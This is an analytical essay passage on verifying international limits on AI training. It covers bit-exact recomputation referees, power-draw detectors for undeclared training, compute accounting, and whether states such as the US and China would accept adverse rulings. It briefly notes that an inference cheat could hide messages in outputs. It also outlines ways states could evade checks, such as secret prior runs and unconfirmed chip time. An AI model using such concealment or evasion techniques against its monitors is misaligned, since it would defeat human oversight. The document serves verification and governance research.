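Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, objects that any tolerance leaves room for cheating. He studied inference (running a finished model), where a cheat could hide messages in the output or run unreported computations. He showed that software can reproduce the rounding of several Nvidia chips exactly without slowing down the original work. If others can extend this to training, the referee would do better to use a threshold to choose which steps to examine and an exact test to decide them. A government is more likely to contest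 a judgement about what counts as a small difference than a multiplication it can repeat.

### What a ruling proves

A referee that uses an exact test decides only whether the disputed output follows from the inputs both parties accepted and the operation the agreed model prescribes. If it does not, the party did not carry out the run as it described. The referee needs no witnesses and no standard of proof such as reasonable grounds, and anyone with the inputs can repeat the check.

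The ruling does not show why the output is wrong. The party may have cheated, its software may have a bug, or a chip may have malfunctioned. Under an exact test, a party loses the dispute over one wrong digit just as it would over a deliberate attempt to corrupt the model.

The ruling also doesn't clear the winner completely, because the referee has confirmed the winner's account of only one operation. The two parties agreed on the steps before it, but they could have made the same mistake or told the same lie. Nobody checks the winner's later steps unless a third party with a different result disputes them.

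### What a ruling leaves open

A state could run its declared training correctly and train a second model in another building. No check on a declared step can reveal this, just as verifying a country's declared uranium does not show that its declaration is complete. Finding undeclared training takes other instruments. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current drawn by a chip for 23.4 hours and trained a detector to recognise permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training interleaved with permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It can fail if recordings of the permitted work are missing or corrupt.

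*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record commitments to all the data entering and leaving a computing centre, so that the operator could later show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. The proposal explicitly does not cover whether that work is allowed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests taps that would log random samples of the data passing through the chips. All these instruments work only where inspectors know the chips exist.

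A commitment binds a party to an input file but does not show what the file contains or where it came from. If a state declares that a dataset consists of medical records, the referee can confirm that the trainer used that dataset, but someone would have to read it to learn whether the description is true. The initial model raises a harder problem, since a state could declare a short run that starts from a model it had already trained in a large, unreported run. Every step of the short run would check out, because the referee takes the starting checkpoint as given.

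Gensyn makes a similar point about its own product, which guarantees that an output came from the declared model and data, but not that the model is right. Canetti and colleagues say the protocols suit fully specified computations whose inputs the verifier can read in full. A state that kept its data secret would not meet that condition. Verde's referee receives the data in advance, and Su and colleagues leave privacy during audits to future work.

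A referee would decide whether a disputed training step was computed correctly, but whether the run broke an agreement depends on what the agreement prohibits. Suppose a treaty limited how much computing a state could use to train one model. The referee would find nothing wrong with a run that exceeded the limit if every step was computed correctly, and would rule against a run far below the limit if a faulty chip had caused an error in the disputed step.

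The referee makes a finding, in the sense used for the chemical and nuclear cases. Attribution is simple, because the party that sent the commitment is responsible for it. To judge non-compliance, someone would still have to decide what the treaty means, whether the error was deliberate and how serious it was.

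## Would a rival state accept the ruling? The argument from precedent

A referee can rule correctly on a training step and still not change what the losing state does. North Korea had agreed to IAEA inspections, and the IAEA's measurements of its plutonium were sound, but the country refused to let inspectors into the two sites that might have explained them. No state has faced a ruling on AI training, so any prediction has to rely on cases like this one, and these cases support two opposed predictions.

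### Two opposed arguments

The pessimistic argument is about what the loser has at stake:

1. States reject adverse findings when accepting them would cost a great deal.
2. Under an agreement that limits AI training, accepting an adverse ruling would cost a great deal.
3. The losing state will therefore reject the ruling.

The optimistic argument is about the quality of the evidence:

1. Accused states could keep rejecting findings on Syria and Iran because outsiders had no way to check the evidence.
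2. Anyone who has the inputs can recompute a disputed training step.
3. A state would therefore find it harder to keep rejecting a ruling on such a step.

Both conclusions could be true, since a state may reject a ruling and suffer more for it than Syria or Iran did.

### Testing the pessimistic argument

Assad's Syria, Iran and North Korea all rejected findings that would have been damaging to accept, as did the United States over Iraq in 2003. But this is only a tendency. Libya made a large concession when it gave up its hidden weapons programme, and got better relations with the United States and Britain in return. Libya confessed before the IAEA had reported anything against it, so its case shows that a state will give up a programme for enough benefit, but is weaker evidence of how a state would respond to a ruling.

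The word "reject" is also too broad, because a state can deny a violation and still correct it. Assad's government destroyed its declared chemical stockpile without ever admitting that it had used such weapons. A state that lost a dispute over a training run might likewise denounce the referee in public and quietly redo the run within the limit. Its rival would probably accept that, because it cares more about the limit being respected than about getting a confession.

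AI limits would plausibly carry high stakes. A state that restrains itself while others do not could fall behind strategically, as Baker and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Some proposed limits are also severe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty to stop the development of AI far more capable than people, which they believe could wipe out humanity. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, four times the limit. A state that broke such a rule would be seeking an advantage that its rival had given up.

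How much a state loses by accepting a ruling depends on the consequences. If the agreement only required the loser to redo the run from the last agreed checkpoint, the state would lose computing time. In the million-step run described earlier, the two accounts diverge at step 437,216. Every later step depends on that one, so the state would have to repeat 562,785 steps, or 56 per cent of the run. That is a lot of computing, but the state would not have to confess to anything. Scher and colleagues, however, envisage sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt a state's development of superintelligence. A government that expected those consequences would be in a position closer to Iran's. Negotiators could make rulings easier to accept by choosing milder remedies, but those would also do less to deter cheating.

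### Testing the optimistic argument

Accused states benefited when outsiders could not check the evidence, as with the unpublished expert reports on Douma and the documents that Iran calls forgeries. But the states that rejected the findings often withheld the missing evidence themselves, as Syria did with the Douma cylinders. Better evidence about the chlorine led Russia to drop one argument, but not to change its conclusion.

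Anyone who has the inputs can recompute a step. The inputs include the model's parameters and the training data, which a state would guard closely. However, the referee ends up checking one operation, whose inputs are a small part of the whole. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers holds about 16.8 million parameters, roughly 0.2 per cent of a model with 8 billion. A state could publish that table, the numbers it multiplied the table by, and short proofs that they match its commitments. Any university could then repeat the multiplication.

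If the referee published the disputed multiplication, outsiders could check it themselves, whereas only a few laboratories can analyse the IAEA's dust samples. But publication might reveal something about the training data, because the numbers passing through a model during training depend on that data. It would also settle only whether the multiplication was correct, not whether the state had used the right program.

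A rough model shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose state B has lost a dispute with state A. Let *a* be what B loses by accepting the ruling, *w* what it loses if it rejects the ruling and A leaves the agreement, and *s* what it would lose if every other state believed the ruling and acted on it. If a share *p* of the other states do so, B does better to accept when

*a* < *w* + *p* × *s*

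Recomputation can raise *p*, but the pessimist worries about *a*. With invented figures of *a* = 30, *w* = 10 and *s* = 40, B should accept the ruling once more than half of the other states believe it. If *a* is 60, B does better to reject the ruling even if every other state believes it, because *w* and *s* add up to only 50.

Syria and Iran faced almost none of the loss *w*, because they had little to gain from their accusers' restraint. In a deal between two AI powers, A's restraint would be B's main benefit, and B would risk losing it by rejecting a ruling. This is a better reason for optimism than the arithmetic. It does not guarantee that B would accept a ruling, however, since the 2015 nuclear deal also exchanged restraint for benefits, and the United States withdrew from it.

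### State A challenges state B

Suppose A and B have agreed to limit each run to 10²⁴ operations. B declares a run of 5 × 10²³, half the limit. Before training starts, B names its chips and sends A commitments to the starting model, the program, and the data in the order it will be used. During the run, B sends commitments to 100 checkpoints.

Suppose A thinks B's finished model is too capable for a training run of the size B reported. A can dispute a particular step only if it, or someone it trusts, can rerun that step, which takes B's checkpoint, B's data and suitable chips. If A has none of these, B's account will go unchallenged, but that is hardly evidence that the account is true, just as the lack of any reported diversion in Iran since inspectors lost access to the enrichment plants is hardly evidence that none has occurred.

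Suppose instead that a team that A trusts reruns one interval of B's training and gets a different checkpoint from the one B declared. The referee narrows the difference to a single multiplication and finds B's output wrong. A will say that B did extra training that it never declared, but the ruling supports only the claim that one declared output does not follow from its declared inputs. B can argue that this does not establish undeclared training, and it can also attack the ruling itself.

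### Objections to the referee and the program

B could say that the referee had no authority to rule. Syria and Russia made this objection to the IIT, and Iran makes it to IAEA demands that rely on revived UN resolutions. Recomputing the step does not answer this objection, because a correct result does not give the referee authority over a state. A and B would have to answer it in advance by naming the referee and defining its powers in their agreement. B could then no longer complain, as Russia did about the IIT, that its opponents had created the body during the dispute.

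States could still quarrel over authority after consenting in advance. Iran had accepted the snapback procedure, but a dispute arose because nobody had the job of deciding whether its conditions were met. An agreement on AI would therefore need to specify who may start a challenge, on what grounds, and who decides whether those grounds exist.

Choosing a referee would be difficult for the two states most likely to need one. Asked whether a dialogue with the United States was a sufficient framework for governing AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China wanted the UN to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). President Donald Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military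 SI* reports. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

Scher and colleagues would avoid a global body at first and put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its initial members. The IAEA's Board can outvote an accused state, but a council of two would probably split one to one over any alleged breach by either member. Recomputation would help somewhat, because the members would not need to vote on the arithmetic, but they would still have to agree on how to respond to the result.

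B could also claim that the referee ran the wrong version of the software or used chips that round differently. Iran raised a similar objection when it called the IAEA's calculation of the uranium missing from its Tehran laboratory "not correct". The dispute over the Douma cylinder was also about an assumption in a calculation, in that case how low helicopters fly.

Recomputation answers this objection if the parties fixed the program and the type of chip before the run, and if the referee can reproduce that chip's rounding exactly. Otherwise, the parties can dispute the recomputed result too. Hardware is an obstacle for the United States and China. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that American licences allow, because China was building its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military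 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The rounding software and the trials of honest runs described earlier covered only American chip designs.

Someone would have to repeat that work on Chinese chips. China would have little reason to trust tolerances that American engineers had measured alone, and vice versa. The two sides would need to run the trials together before either had anything to lose from the result.

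B might instead admit the wrong digit and blame a faulty chip. South Korea did something similar when it attributed its undeclared experiments to a few scientists. An agreement should probably allow for such explanations, because a state that can admit to an accident has less need to deny the facts, though repeated accidents would be harder to excuse.

### Objections to the commitments and to access

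If the evidence came from B's own commitments, B could deny that they were genuine. Russia raised a similar objection in June 2026, when it questioned the chain of custody of the chemical weapons found in Syria. The referee cannot answer B's objection by recomputation, because it takes the commitments as given and checks what follows from them.

B could answer most of this objection by adding a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, to each commitment and sending copies to A and the referee at the time. Nobody could then alter a commitment without the others noticing. This is stronger than any custody record for bombs or samples, which many people have to handle.

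B could still claim that someone had stolen its key or sabotaged its computers. Iran has blamed sabotage for the uranium particles at its undeclared sites, and such claims are hard to disprove. The agreement could make each state responsible for whatever its key had signed until it reported the key stolen, much as a bank treats a lost card. That rule would sometimes be unfair to a state that had been hacked, but without it any state could try to avoid blame by claiming its key had been stolen.

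Access to secret parameters and data is a harder problem. Iran fears that inspectors' information will help its enemies choose targets. B would fear theft, since anyone who copies the parameters has the model. Recomputation makes this worse, because a faithful rerun needs the information that B most wants to protect.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that a verifier could rerun part of a state's declared work in a mutually trusted data centre, which every party is confident will not leak. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues also list it as an unsolved problem, and propose small clusters of chips that both sides could physically secure. About 100 chips could redo 1 per cent of the work of 10,000 similar chips in the time the original run took, provided the model fits on them. Guards from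 two countries could watch a room of that size, but each state would also have to trust the chips, the software and the other state's technicians.

If B refuses all access, Baker and colleagues see two ways to treat the refusal. The parties could presume that it indicates a violation, which Baker and colleagues say happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or they could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The presumption would be weak in an AI training dispute, because an innocent state might also refuse in order to protect a valuable model. Finding a procedural violation requires no inference about what B is hiding. The IAEA's Board took this approach in June 2025, when it found that Iran's failures to cooperate were themselves non-compliance. Iran rejected that finding too, but it had to argue about its own conduct, which other states could judge for themselves.

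### Undeclared computing

Either side could object that the other is training undeclared models. If A loses its challenge, it can say that B's declared run was only for show and that the real one took place elsewhere. In 2003, American officials similarly maintained that Iraq had a revived nuclear programme, although inspectors had found none. If B loses, it can say that A has hidden runs of its own and that the ruling punishes the more open party.

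Recomputation answers neither complaint. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking declared uses of computing and ruling out undeclared ones, much as nuclear inspectors separate the correctness of a state's declaration from its completeness. To rule out undeclared uses, inspectors would have to account for all the work done in known data centres and look for hidden ones. The precedent is Syria, where Assad's government had a stock of chemical weapons that it never declared.

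For known data centres, Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier confirms as many entries as possible, and the operator then shows that the unconfirmed chip time is too short for a violation. Even a small unconfirmed share can be enough for one. A centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. Suppose each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half the theoretical peak of an Nvidia H100, a common training chip. If the verifier could confirm only 95 per cent of the chip-hours, the remaining 1.08 million would be enough for about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice the limit in the draft treaty. The verifier would have to confirm more than 97 per cent to rule out a banned run.

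Hidden computing is harder still. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation fell. Monitoring known facilities and tracking new chips from the few factories that make them would remain effective for longer. The paper estimates that a search could still find most facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips, unless the owner was trying to hide them. Smaller facilities are much harder to find. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 such chips would reach the draft treaty's limit in little more than two days.

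Public knowledge of chip ownership is also incomplete. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the others are traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They rely on open sources, and intelligence agencies may know more.

A state's computing may not be on its own territory either. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing would come from data centres rented abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The forecast predates the latest American restrictions, which are meant to close both routes. A safeguards agreement covers nuclear material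 on a state's territory. An AI agreement that copied this rule would miss a Chinese company's training run in a rented centre abroad, unless the host country also took part.

Scher and colleagues would assign much of the search to member states' intelligence and police agencies. These agencies would combine their own information with supply-chain records, mandatory reports, whistleblower accounts and short-notice inspections. The treaty would also support independent efforts by the United States and China to verify each other's compliance.

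Using national intelligence to look for hidden data centres is realistic, since neither government would rely on anyone else for something so important. But it would bring back the kind of evidence that recomputation was supposed to replace. Such evidence is sometimes false, like the documents about Iraqi uranium purchases. If A announced that its spies had found a hidden data centre, B could call the evidence fabricated, and other states could not settle the matter by running a program.

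Intelligence is more useful for deciding where to look. In Iran, inspectors followed up some tips with their own measurements of uranium. An AI agreement would need an equivalent, such as a right to visit a suspected site at short notice and count the chips there. Chips are easier to move than a contaminated building, so a delay of even a few days could make the visit worthless.

### What the proposals leave out

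The technical proposals cover little of what happens after a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did not model how the United States and China would verify that the other was enforcing the rules at home, or what response to a detected violation would deter others. They also leave open how signatories would settle disputes. They treat these as questions of institutional design and say that the answers will determine whether enforcement works in practice.

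Scher and Thiergart also set enforcement aside and assume that governments have the political will to cooperate. That assumption is reasonable for studying instruments, but it doesn't help predict how a state would respond to losing, because an adverse ruling would test that will. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the will to adopt their treaty does not yet exist.

Some safeguards against abuse could also protect a violator. Baker and colleagues warn that verification tools could also be used for coercion, for instance if chips could be disabled remotely, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The precaution is sensible, since no state would install equipment that a rival could use to shut down its data centres. But if the accused state or a close ally were one of those parties, it could block enforcement by withholding approval, much like a veto in the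 UN Security Council.

Even if everyone could confirm that an AI training run used fewer operations than the limit, someone would still have to show that the limit reduces the danger it was meant to reduce, and a referee cannot do that. A state could accept every ruling and still argue that the rule was pointless. States have rarely made that argument about chlorine, because nobody disputes that gassing people in an apartment building is dangerous.

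### The United States and China in November 2026

The United States and China have not agreed on any limit that a referee could enforce. They held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

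According to United Daily News, both sides confirmed 27 November for the next round of talks, but it is unclear whether they met. On 10 November, Bessent had said the round was meant for sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

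None of these subjects would require either country to accept a ruling against itself, though an alert channel could come closest. If the United States used it to report a cyberattack and blamed a Chinese model, China would have to decide how to respond to a claim it could not check. Bessent has already said that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

The dialogue also depends on a relationship that could quickly get worse. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither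 side announced a major breakthrough. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and the two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

The most substantial result of the Shenzhen meeting would be hard to verify. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, but VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has defined a major military action or explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Without a text, a state accused of breaking the rule could deny having agreed to it in that form.

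The accusation closest to a dispute over training is the United States' claim that Chinese firms have copied American AI models. China has rejected the claim as "groundless". A developer can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Much of the evidence would be in the American companies' records of who used their models, which China could not check independently.

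Recomputation would do little to settle a dispute over whether a Chinese firm trained its model on an American model's answers. If the firm gave a referee its program, data and checkpoints, the referee could confirm that the firm had trained on a particular file, but not that the file contained those answers. The firm would also have to reveal its data to clear itself, and the United States would have to reveal its companies' records to prove the charge.
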